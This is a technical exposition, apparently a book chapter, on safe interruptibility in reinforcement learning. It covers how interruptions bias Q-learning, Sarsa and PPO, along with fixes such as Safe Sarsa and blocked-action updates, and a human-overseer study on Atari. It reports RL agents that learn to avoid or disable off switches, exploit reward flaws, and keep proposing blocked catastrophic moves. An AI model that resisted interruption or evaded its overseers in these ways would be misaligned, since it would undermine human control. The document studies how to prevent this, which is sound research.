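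The values in the example are consistent with a problem in which s3 and s4 are equally likely, reaching s4 earns 2/3, and reaching s3 earns nothing. The value of s1 is then 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1/3, and discounting it by one step gives γ/3 for option a.

Now suppose the operator interrupts every episode that reaches s3, and the program deletes the whole episode. Of 1,000 episodes that begin with a, 500 reach s4 and earn 2/3, and the program deletes the other 500. The remaining episodes all went from s1 to s4, so the learner values s1 at 2/3 and option a at 2γ/3. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for a rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while b stays at 0.45. The agent now chooses a, which takes it to s3 more often and causes more interruptions.

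The operator doesn't have to interrupt every visit for this to happen. Let x be the share of visits to s3 that the operator interrupts. Of the 1,000 episodes, 500 still reach s4, and 500 × (1 − x) reach s3 and stay in the record. The estimated value of s1 is the total reward divided by the number of episodes kept:

(500 × 2/3) / (500 + 500 × (1 − x)) = 2 / (3 × (2 − x))

Option a overtakes b when this exceeds 1/2, which happens when x is greater than 2/3. The discount factor doesn't affect the threshold because it multiplies both options equally.

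| Share of visits to s3 interrupted | Estimated value of s1 | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | b |
| 1/2 | 0.44 | b |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | tie |
| 9/10 | 0.61 | a |
| 1 | 0.67 | a |

Collecting more episodes would not help, because the estimate settles at 0.61 if the operator keeps interrupting 90% of the visits to s3. The error is also the reverse of the one in the warehouse, where keeping the interrupted trips taught the robot to avoid the operator. Deleting the interrupted episodes hides the failures and draws the agent towards the place where the operator keeps having to step in.

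### Deleting only the operator's steps

The program in this example deletes too much. The agent's own step from s1 to s3 was a valid sample of where s1 leads, because the operator took over only afterwards. If the program deleted only the operator's steps, s1 would lead to s3 half the time in the learner's data. With bootstrapping, the learner would again value s1 at 1/3, provided it had an accurate estimate of s3's value. But if the operator interrupted every visit to s3, the learner would have no uninterrupted steps from which to learn that estimate.

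In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) work out when deleting single steps is safe. They study agents that learn side by side, where interrupting one can distort what another learns. In their opening example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which lets both cars go faster. Adam then can't brake safely when the road is snowy.

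The proof uses a simpler game, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if their choices match. Each agent sees its own choice and the reward, but not the other's choice. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but chooses randomly 20% of the time, so it picks 0 in 10% of its steps. The first agent then earns an average of 0.1 by choosing 0. If an operator starts forcing the second agent to choose 1 in 90% of its steps, the second agent picks 0 in 1% of its steps, and the first agent's average for choosing 0 falls to 0.01. The first agent's records now reflect the operator's behaviour as well as the second agent's.

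If every agent receives a signal whenever the operator interrupts any of them, the program can delete those steps. In the remaining steps, the second agent picks 0 in 10% of cases, and the first agent's average returns to 0.1. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deletion works whenever the chance of an interruption, given the state and actions, does not depend on the reward or the next state. This holds if the operator decides whether to interrupt before seeing the result of a step.

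An operator who sees the result of a step before deciding whether to delete it may bias what the agent learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe a program that removes every step leading to a particular state. The learner then estimates that the state is unreachable and overestimates the probability of every other destination. The s3 example has the same error, but there it comes from deleting whole episodes.

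Even a perfect filter may leave traces of an interruption if the agent has a memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones whose controller keeps a running summary of what it has observed. During an override, the controller keeps updating this summary while somebody else chooses the manoeuvres. Conrad and colleagues found that the summary then held less usable information about the task, and that collisions became more likely after the controller took over again. They also tested three controllers redesigned to account for interruptions, the best of which had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard one.

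They tested interruptions during use, not ways of cleaning training data, but the same problem probably affects training too. Deleting the overridden steps still leaves the steps just after them, in which the agent chose its actions with a memory that the override had altered.

### Counting rare episodes more heavily

Importance weighting keeps the rest of the record and corrects for how often the operator lets each kind of episode happen. In the version Armstrong studies, the weight for an action's value is a product over all the later decisions in the episode:

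weight = product of (chance under the agent's own policy / chance with the operator present)

For each decision, reweighting compares how likely the action actually carried out was with and without the operator's influence. An episode counts ten times if the operator made an action in it ten times rarer, and half if the operator made the action twice as common.

Suppose the operator in the s3 example interrupts 90% of visits and always forces an action that the agent's own policy would never choose. Of the 1,000 episodes that begin with a, 500 go to s4 and have a weight of 1. Another 450 reach s3 and are cut short by the operator. They have a weight of 0 because the agent's policy could not have produced them. The last 50 reach s3 and continue undisturbed. Each had a one in ten chance of doing so and gets a weight of 10, so together they count as 500 episodes. The weighted rewards total 500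 × 2/3, or about 333. Dividing by 1,000 gives 1/3, the correct value of s1, and the agent chooses b.

Ordinary importance sampling does the final division by the number of episodes, while weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights. Both numbers are 1,000 here, but in a real sample they usually differ. The weighted estimate is an average of rewards the agent received, so unlike the ordinary estimate, it can't fall outside their range.

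Neither version works if the operator interrupts every visit, because there are no episodes left to count more heavily. The program also needs the correct probability of each interruption. If it used 40% as the share of visits to s3 on which the operator left the agent alone, when the true figure was 10%, it would give each of the 50 surviving episodes a weight of only 2.5. The weights would add up to 625, weighted importance sampling would give 333/625, or 0.53, and the agent would choose a again.

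The probability that a human operator will step in is hard to estimate, and it may depend on things that nobody recorded. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by having the program draw a random number to decide whether to obey when someone presses the stop button. The designer then knows the exact probability that the program will obey, but the button occasionally does nothing.

### Weights that grow too fast

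To make a stop button reliable, a designer will want the agent's chance of disobeying it to shrink over time. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* shows that importance weighting can fail if that chance shrinks too quickly.

In the example, the agent reaches a point where it can take a better route with a reward of −1 or a worse route with a reward of −3. Its own policy picks each half the time, so the true value is −2. In episode n, there is a 1/(n log n) probability that the operator leaves the agent alone, where log is the natural logarithm. Otherwise, the operator forces it to take the worse route.

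The agent keeps taking both routes forever. The chances of being left alone get smaller, but their sum grows without limit and the episodes are independent, so the agent is guaranteed to take the cheap route infinitely often. However, the sum grows so slowly that it reaches only about 3.4 over the first million episodes, which means the operator would leave the agent alone only three or four times on average in that period.

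Suppose the agent takes the cheap route in episode n = 1,000,000. The agent's own policy takes this route half the time, but with the operator present the probability was only 1/(2n log n). The episode's weight is the ratio of these two probabilities, n log n, or about 13.8 million.

Almost all the earlier episodes took the lower-reward route, and each has a weight of about 1/2. Ignoring any earlier episodes that took the higher-reward route, the weighted rewards are −13.8 million from this one episode and −1.5 million from all the rest. Ordinary importance sampling divides the total by the number of episodes, one million, and gives −15.3, while weighted importance sampling divides it by the sum of the weights, 14.3 million, and gives −1.07.

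If a long run of low-return episodes follows, the ordinary estimate drifts towards −1.5 and the weighted estimate towards −3. Then another high-return episode with an even larger weight shifts both estimates again, so neither ever settles at −2.

Deletion would do better in this case. The operator interrupts regardless of which route the agent was about to take, so the uninterrupted episodes are a fair sample and their plain average converges to −2. However, only three or four episodes in a million are uninterrupted, so convergence would be too slow to be practical.

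Armstrong also proves that both versions of importance weighting converge if the chance of the agent being left alone in episode n falls only as fast as 1/log n. At episode 1,000,000, that chance is still about 1 in 14. An episode in which the operator leaves the agent alone then has a weight of about 14, which hardly moves an average over a million episodes. By then, the operator would have left the agent alone in roughly 79,000 episodes.

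The proof assumes that the problem has finitely many states and actions, that the agent's own policy can reach all of them, and that the interruptions at different steps are independent. Armstrong's general condition also allows declines somewhat faster than 1/log n, but a chance of 1/n is already too small in the two-route example.

Convergence in the long run helps little when episodes are long, because the weights multiply. If an episode contains five decisions and the agent has a 1 in 14 chance of being left alone at each, it gets through all five undisturbed about once in 500,000 episodes, and that episode would have a weight of about 500,000. According to *Abstract Reward Processes* (2024), methods based on importance sampling typically converge to the correct value, but their variance grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

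The variance can be infinite even within a single episode. In Armstrong's example, the agent earns 1 for each lap of a loop. Suppose an attempted lap succeeds with probability 0.5, and the operator allows the attempt with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends the episode. Each extra lap makes an episode 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 times as likely and multiplies its weight by 1/0.4 = 2.5. The average stays finite because the episode's contribution to it changes by a factor of about 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 per lap. But the variance depends on the square of the weight, which grows by a factor of 6.25 per lap. Since 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25, each longer episode adds more to the variance than the last, making it infinite.

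The estimate still converges despite its infinite variance, because the interruption rate in this loop is fixed and the average is finite. But the usual error bars are meaningless. The estimate can look stable for thousands of episodes and then jump when one unusually long run finishes without interruption. Armstrong's proof deals with this by separating episodes shorter than a cut-off from longer ones. The short episodes have limited weights, and the long ones are so rare under the agent's own policy that their contribution to the average disappears as the cut-off rises.

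### Interruptions that depend on each other

Multiplying the chances for each step is correct only if interruptions at different steps are independent, which they aren't when a takeover lasts several steps.

Suppose an agent passes through two steps, and each gives a reward of 1 if the agent acts and 0 if the operator does. Acting in the first step has a value of 2 under the agent's own policy, because the agent will also act in the second. The operator takes over both steps in half the episodes and neither in the other half. If the program calculates the weight from the second step alone, where the agent is free half the time, the weight is 2. But an agent that was free in the first step is always free in the second, so this counts every such episode twice, and ordinary importance sampling gives an estimate of 4. The program can correct this by using the chance of the whole sequence instead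 of multiplying the chances for each step. Given that the agent acted in the first step, the weight is then 1 and the estimate is 2.

Armstrong gives an example that this adjustment can't repair. The operator takes over exactly one of the two steps in every episode, choosing between them with equal probability. The interruption rate is fixed at one half, and each step looks well covered in the data, because the agent often acts in both the first and the second. But it never acts in both during the same episode, so it never earns 2. Every recorded episode in which it acts in the first step earns a total of 1 from there, the same as acting in the second. Armstrong concludes that the agent will give both actions the same value, although under its own policy the first is worth 2 and the second 1. (The paper prints 3/2 for the first, but the policy it defines collects both rewards.)

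An operator who always helps once and then lets the robot finish alone would produce data like this. To learn what the robot can do without help, the operator would sometimes have to leave it alone for an entire episode.

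## Q-learning and Sarsa under repeated interruption

When the operator always takes over exactly one of two steps, Q-learning can find the answer that averaging whole episodes misses, because it learns from single steps. Suppose the program records the operator's move as a different action, which earns 0. In some episodes, the agent acts in the second step and learns that its action is worth 1. In the others, it acts in the first step, earns 1, and reaches a state where the best action is worth 1. The target for the first action is therefore 1 + 1 = 2, which is correct.

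Sarsa learns a different value from the same episodes because its target uses the action actually taken next. Whenever the agent acts in the first step, the operator acts in the second, so the target is 1 + 0 = 1.

### A stop button that sometimes fails

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three components. The initiation function I gives a number between 0 and 1 for each situation, such as 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff or the operator has sent a stop signal. The interruption policy chooses the actions during the interruption, for example stepping back from the edge. The last component, θ, is also between 0 and 1 and caps the probability of an interruption, which is θ × I. The chance that the robot executes action a in state s is then

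θ × I(s) × (chance of a under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × (chance of a under the agent's own policy)

If the operator has pressed the button and θ is 0.9, the robot follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and the agent's own policy with probability 0.1. The interruption policy always steps back and the agent's own policy steps back 20% of the time, so the robot steps back with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

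θ is the chance that the program obeys once somebody has pressed the button, with a fresh random draw at every step. The learner sees the same states and rewards as usual, and only its behaviour changes, so the interruption isn't part of the task it is learning.

The definition of safe interruptibility compares the reward that the agent's own policy and the best possible policy would each earn from some moment in interrupted training onward, if all interruptions stopped then. Both policies continue from the same history. A policy is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some schedule raises θ to 1 while the gap between these two amounts shrinks to 0. A weaker version requires only the average gap over time to shrink to 0. Both versions allow interruptions to bias the agent for a long time, provided the bias eventually disappears.

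θ can't start at 1, because an agent that the operator always overrides in some state never finds out what its other actions there would do. It can't rise too quickly either. Suppose a state has two actions, and the operator presses the button on every visit and always forces the same one. If the agent doesn't currently prefer the other action, it tries that action only when the program disobeys the button, the agent happens to explore, and the random choice falls on that action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is enough for both the chance of disobeying and the chance of exploring to fall in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state. If both equal 1/√n, the chance of trying the action on visit n is 1/(2n). These chances add up without limit, but very slowly, to about 5 tries in the first 10,000 visits and 7 in the first million.

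If the chance of disobeying fell as 1/n instead, the expected total number of tries would be only about 1.3, and the estimate could stay wrong forever. Under the permitted schedule, the button still fails once in every 100 presses at visit 10,000. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

### Where the interruption enters the update

Q-learning and Sarsa both update the estimate for the action that was actually executed, and they differ only in the target:

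Q-learning target = reward + γ × highest estimate in the next state

Sarsa target = reward + γ × estimate for the next executed action

The operator's choice of next action therefore enters Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, which uses a discount factor of 0.5, shows the effect. In the starting state, action b earns 0.9, while action a earns 1 but leads to the second state. There, a earns 1 again, but with probability θ the operator forces the agent to take b, which earns 0.

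Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2. Once θ reaches 0.5, it is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, where 0.25 is the most the second state can contribute after discounting and 0.5 is the most all later rewards can add. Always choosing b is worth 1.8.

To see what each algorithm would learn, suppose that both actions in the second state lead back to the start, and that exploration has died out. The estimates for the two actions in the starting state settle at these values:

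| Algorithm | Action a | Action b | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, any θ below 1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | a |
| Sarsa, no interruptions | 2.00 | 1.90 | a |
| Sarsa, θ = 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.80 | b |
| Sarsa, θ close to 1 | 1.45 | 1.80 | b |

When θ is 0.5, Sarsa's estimates in the second state are 1.9 for a and 0.9 for b. The target for entering that state is 1 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.95 if the operator leaves the agent alone and 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 if the operator forces b. Half the updates use each target, so the estimate settles at their average, 1.70. Sarsa switches to b once θ exceeds 0.3, and its preference for b grows as the stop button becomes more reliable.

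Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe Sarsa. When the agent reaches the next state, the program draws an action from the agent's own policy and uses the estimate for that action in the target, whatever the operator makes the agent do. In the example, the estimates return to 2 and 1.9. Unlike importance weighting, Safe Sarsa doesn't require the probability of an interruption, and it can keep the operator's steps. When the operator forces b in the second state, that step still correctly updates the estimate for b there, because it shows what b leads to.

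Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run the agent. It explores in long random stretches, which interruptions tend to break up. If a new stretch began at step t with probability 1/t, the chance of disobeying the button could fall no faster than 1/log log t, and the button would still fail 38% of the time at step one million. They make the agent explore more often, so the chance can fall as fast as 1/log t, which reduces the failure rate at that step to 7%.

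### When the override depends on the whole policy

For Q-learning and Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator reacts to the agent's current state. Langlois and Everitt's model of overrides, the modified-action Markov decision process, covers this case and also that of a supervisor who inspects the agent's entire policy before deciding whether to step in. They use "virtual policy" for the agent's own rule for choosing actions and "empirical policy" for the behaviour that results after any overrides.

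In an ordinary decision problem, several ways of stating the learner's objective lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives can lead to different policies when somebody can modify the agent's actions.

| Objective | What the learner uses | Overrides it accounts for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Best next action | None | Q-learning |
| Virtual policy value | Next action drawn from the agent's own policy | None | Virtual Sarsa |
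| Empirical policy value | Next executed action | Later ones, but not the current one | Empirical Sarsa |
| Reward maximisation | Total reward of whole episodes | Current and later ones | Evolution strategies |

Virtual Sarsa uses the same update as Safe Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa, and it treats overrides inconsistently. Its estimate for an action includes the effects of later overrides, but it picks the action with the highest estimate as if that action would not be overridden.

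Leike and colleagues suggested in 2017 that Q-learning ignores such modifications because it is off-policy, while Sarsa responds to them because it is on-policy. The table contradicts this explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they can end up with policies that differ from Q-learning's and from each other's. For algorithms that bootstrap, the result depends on which next action goes into the target.

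Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best values for the problem without overrides if every action keeps occurring in every state. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its objective has a solution, which it sometimes doesn't. In their counterexample, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the agent's policy always chooses 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the policy always picks action 1, trying 3 once is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the learner should switch to 3. But if the policy always picks 3, the override lowers the value of 3 to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so the learner should switch back. If the policy mixes the two, 3 has a higher value than 1, so the learner should choose 3 every time.

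### A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation

To test these predictions, Langlois and Everitt built a small problem in which the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. 10% of the time, it ends up in the one it didn't choose. It can then complete the task as intended, which earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, which gives the agent a reward of −3.

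Each of four algorithms had 100 training runs of 10 million steps, and every run of a given algorithm produced the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the problem.

| Algorithm | First choice | Behaviour in the task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
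| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Completes | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy, which maximised reward directly, adapted its behaviour to the supervisor.

Q-learning does poorly because it records the executed action. When the supervisor aborts the task, the −3 goes into the entry for "abort". The entry for "exploit" in the real task changes only on the rare occasions when the supervisor allows that action, which then earns 3. Q-learning therefore values choosing the real task at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, while the agent averages −2.6. Empirical Sarsa uses the abort that usually follows, so it correctly values the real task at −2.6 and chooses the simulation.

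At the start of training, the program's tie-breaking happened to make Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa choose the real task and complete it honestly. All three then moved away from this policy, although their average reward fell. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may still be the best algorithms here, because their repeated failures make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. This argument is reasonable for a test in which an abort does no harm outside the program, but on a physical machine the designer would have to rely on the supervisor to catch every attempt.

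### Ignoring overrides and ignoring damage

Langlois and Everitt also used two grid puzzles designed by Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent must cross a square where a supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping it permanently, unless it first takes a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of the agent's choices.

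The designers wanted the agent to leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the Empirical Sarsa agent avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The result for Virtual Sarsa and the off switch is the least certain, because individual runs fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate probably caused this. They had chosen a fixed rate because, with a gradually shrinking one, the agent learned extremely slowly how bad a permanent stop was.

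In both puzzles, something replaces the agent's action, so an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's override also ignores the effects of whisky, a damaged motor or a bad compression of its own network. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses causal diagrams to make the general point that an agent that ignores how others may override its decisions will usually get less reward than it could.

The designer can separate the two cases by choosing which action to record. In Langlois and Everitt's version of the whisky puzzle, 10% of the random moves go right, so a drunk agent that proposes a step right takes it only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time. If the program records executed actions, "right" keeps its full value next to the goal, because an executed step right always reaches it, and Q-learning estimates little loss from being drunk. If the program records proposed actions, the estimate for "right"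 averages over all the places where the agent ends up. This lowers the estimates for the drunk states, and the agent learns to avoid the bottle.

The program should record the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the proposed action when the agent has damaged itself. This requires the designer to know which has happened. Like other methods that record proposed actions, it also fails if the modification depends on the agent's whole policy.

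Some interruptions fit neither treatment. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent whose operators switch it off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The agent shouldn't resist the shutdown, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can't do if its estimates leave out the shutdown. They suggest this may need a completely different solution.

### Measuring the bias in a moving cart

Even a simple measurement of interruption bias can go wrong. In *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Möhn trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa that passes each correction back to several earlier steps, on a standard control task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. In the interrupted version, the episode ended with a reward of 0 whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit right of the centre. Möhn measured how long the cart spent on each side of the centre.

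In the first results, interrupted Sarsa(λ) spent 4 to 6 times as many steps on the left as the uninterrupted version, and interrupted Q-learning 2 to 3 times as many. But the counting method would have shown a difference even between two identical agents. Suppose the cart spends 60 steps on the left and 40 on the right before it crosses the line. With interruptions, the episode ends there, and the count is 60 to 40. Without them, the cart might travel beyond the line, come back and spend another 50 steps on the right, making the count 60 to 90. The interrupted agent appears to prefer the left, although both agents behaved the same way until the crossing.

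Möhn corrected this by ignoring everything after the first crossing in the uninterrupted episodes too. The clear effect disappeared, and the direction of the difference changed from run to run. In one run, both algorithms kept the cart further to the right when interrupted. Möhn then repeated the experiment with ten times as much data and compared average positions:

| Algorithm | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Shift |
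|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 | −0.116 | −0.060 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | −0.087 |

Both carts moved slightly to the left, and Q-learning's moved more. But the positions within each condition had a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.5, and Q-learning's distribution stayed stable for six million steps before changing again. Möhn withdrew the original conclusion and wrote that the new experiment had raised "more questions than answers".

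Even a clear shift in Q-learning wouldn't contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem. Möhn's interruptions ended the episode instead of imposing another policy, so they could cut off the rewards for continuing to balance the pole. They also happened at every crossing, which left the learners no chance to explore beyond the line, and the learners approximated the values with a formula instead of storing them in a table. Möhn proposed switching to Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme as a next step.

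### From tables to neural networks

The proofs for Q-learning and both repaired versions of Sarsa assume a finite table with a separate entry for each combination of state and action. They also require the agent to keep trying every combination, which ordinary random exploration may not achieve because the supervisor can override exploratory actions too. The results hold only in the limit and don't show how large the bias is after a finite number of steps.

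Most current systems use neural networks, in which a correction for one state also changes the estimates for others. Many also adjust the probabilities of actions directly rather than choosing the action with the highest estimate. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether such policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. In an appendix, Langlois and Everitt tested an early one, REINFORCE, on a choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the program tended to execute the actions that the agent's policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left an explanation of its behaviour to future work.

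*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in PPO, a widely used successor to REINFORCE. In its setup, a separate recovery controller takes over whenever a simulated robot leaves a safe region around its upright position. PPO assumes that the network being trained chose every action, so the recovery steps bias its updates. Importance weighting doesn't solve this, because the recovery controller always gives the same action in a given state, which leaves the required probability ratio undefined.

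The solution is to omit the recovery steps when adjusting the network's action probabilities, but to keep the rewards from those steps when judging the network's earlier actions. This provably gives an unbiased direction for improvement, because the recovery controller doesn't change as the network learns, so its choices contribute nothing to the calculation of how changing the network would affect the total reward.

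"Unbiased" here refers to the supervised value, which is the opposite of what Safe Sarsa aims for. Suppose the operator in the two-state example always takes over in the second state. With the operator's help, always choosing a is then worth 1.33 and always choosing b is worth 1.8, so the SafeExplorer update would favour b and avoid the operator. Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery controller will remain active after training, which makes the supervised value a sensible target. They also prove a limit on how far it can be from the unaided value:

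difference ≤ 2 × (largest reward) × β / (1 − γ)²

Here β is the discounted share of time the network would spend outside the safe region if it ran alone. With γ = 0.99, the limit is informative only if β is below 1%. Nobody can observe β during training because the network never runs alone.

Three simulated robots, each trained ten times with SafeExplorer, fell between 21 and 255 times less often than with ordinary PPO, and their final rewards were as good or better. Much of that reduction must come from having a recovery controller, since ordinary PPO had none. The comparison on the four-legged Ant robot, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, is better evidence about how to record interventions. SafeExplorer, which omits the recovery steps from the policy update, reached the target reward in all ten runs. A version that included them reached it in two, and a method that recorded them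 under the network's proposed actions never did. SafeExplorer also trains the network to imitate successful recoveries, which added about 2,500 points of reward on Ant, so omitting the recovery steps doesn't account for the whole advantage.

Conrad and colleagues use a similar rule for their drones. They leave overridden steps out of the policy update but still use them to train the critic, which estimates future reward. Their critic also estimates the supervised value, since it learns from what happened with the overrides in place.

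For methods that learn a value for each action, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action, not only on an unsafe action that a safety filter blocked. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by storing both actions. It also filters the agent's next proposed action when computing the target, so the critic learns the value of acting with the filter in place, much as Empirical Sarsa does. A separate penalty discourages proposals that the filter would correct.

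Recording only executed actions can keep the learner from correcting an old mistake. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) considers a safety filter that is itself still learning. Early in training, the filter may let through a dangerous action that earns a high reward. Once the filter starts blocking that action, the learner gets no new evidence about it and may go on proposing it indefinitely. Recording the safe replacement's result under the proposed action doesn't solve the problem either, because the dangerous action then gets credit for that result.

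After each block, Goodall and Belardinelli's method updates the executed action as usual and also updates the blocked action with a target of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, a mistaken estimate of 5 for the blocked action would fall to about 0.6 after 20 blocks. They prove that, with a table of values, the estimates converge to the best that the agent can achieve using only the actions the filter allows. The proof requires nonnegative rewards. If every step gave a reward of -1 until the task was finished, a target of 0 would make the blocked action look better than any useful one. They also built a neural-network version, which the convergence proof doesn't cover. On the Atari game Seaquest, it earned more reward than the other methods they tested while rarely breaking the safety rules.

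## Blocking and penalties in three Atari games

In a predecessor to Goodall and Belardinelli's filter for Seaquest, a person did the blocking. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn other Atari games without ever causing a catastrophe. An agent that learns only from its own mistakes can't do this, because it must cause a catastrophe before it can learn to avoid one.

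Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. An agent can avoid each of these at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

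### From a human overseer to a classifier

For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched the game in slow motion. At each step, the overseer saw the screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead and replaced the reward with a penalty. The program saved every screen and proposed action, with a label showing whether the overseer had blocked the action.

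The researchers then paused the game and used these labels to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the overseer would block an action. The classifier took over the blocking and the penalties for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. It didn't have to learn how to replace a blocked action, because each game had a fixed rule for that. In Pong it always sent "up", and in Space Invaders it sent the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the classifier allowed its choice.

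In Pong, the same classifier also blocked every catastrophe by agents with different network designs and by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

### What the penalty adds to a block

Suppose the paddle in Pong is just above the forbidden area, and the overseer replaces "down" with "up", which earns no points and leads to a position worth 5. If the agent credited this result to "down", both moves would have a target of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, using the experiment's discount factor of 0.99. The agent would then have no reason to stop proposing the blocked move, like the corridor robot that the operator kept away from the stairs.

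If the program replaces the reward with a penalty of 1, the target for "down" falls to −1 + 4.95 = 3.95. As long as the blocking continues, any penalty above 0 puts "down" below "up", because the two proposals otherwise have the same consequences. The size of the penalty matters much more when nobody blocks the move, because the paddle then enters the forbidden area, where it might return a ball and win a point. The penalty has to outweigh anything the agent could gain there.

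In the cart trial, the unbiased penalty equaled the average gain from a rescue. The Atari games have no equivalent figure, because Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophe as an action the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. The penalty therefore only has to produce the right ranking.

### Penalised but not blocked

Saunders and colleagues trained a second set of agents to test whether a penalty would be enough without blocking. The overseer blocked these agents at first, but later the catastrophes went ahead and the agents only received a penalty. The penalty exceeded the best return that agents achieved without oversight by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner. An agent could not earn enough later in the game to make up for the penalty, so an agent with accurate estimates would never choose a catastrophe.

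In Space Invaders, the researchers couldn't set such a large penalty. They used a version of deep Q-learning that clips rewards, turning each one into +1 or −1. The penalty for a catastrophe was therefore no larger than the reward for hitting one invader. Suppose that shooting through a barrier gives the agent two extra hits, 10 and 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, these hits are worth 0.90 + 0.82 = 1.72, so the agent still gains 0.72 after the penalty is subtracted. Saunders and colleagues didn't see their agent use this tactic, but the penalty was too small to rule it out.

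Clipping does less harm when the classifier also blocks the shot. The agent then makes the same move without firing, so it gets no extra hits, and a penalty of 1 is enough to make firing the worse choice.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocked agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, blocking cut deaths from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000. Agents that were only penalised caused far fewer catastrophes than those without oversight, but their catastrophe rate didn't appear to be approaching zero in any of the games.

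The blocked agents improved faster and earned more reward, even though blocking could have made the games harder to learn, since some moves no longer did what the agent proposed. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured reward, at least in Road Runner. They note that penalised agents in that game sometimes got stuck in a way of playing that killed them quickly and gave them large negative rewards, so the totals seem to include the penalties as well as the game score.

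### Why penalised agents relapsed

With a penalty that large, the Pong agents should have stopped entering the forbidden area after a few attempts. To find out why they didn't, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a blocked agent still proposed a catastrophic move after long training. They varied whether the agent picked its actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one, and whether it kept learning.

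| Choice of action | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Most probable | Yes | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Random | No | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Most probable | No | 0 | 0 |

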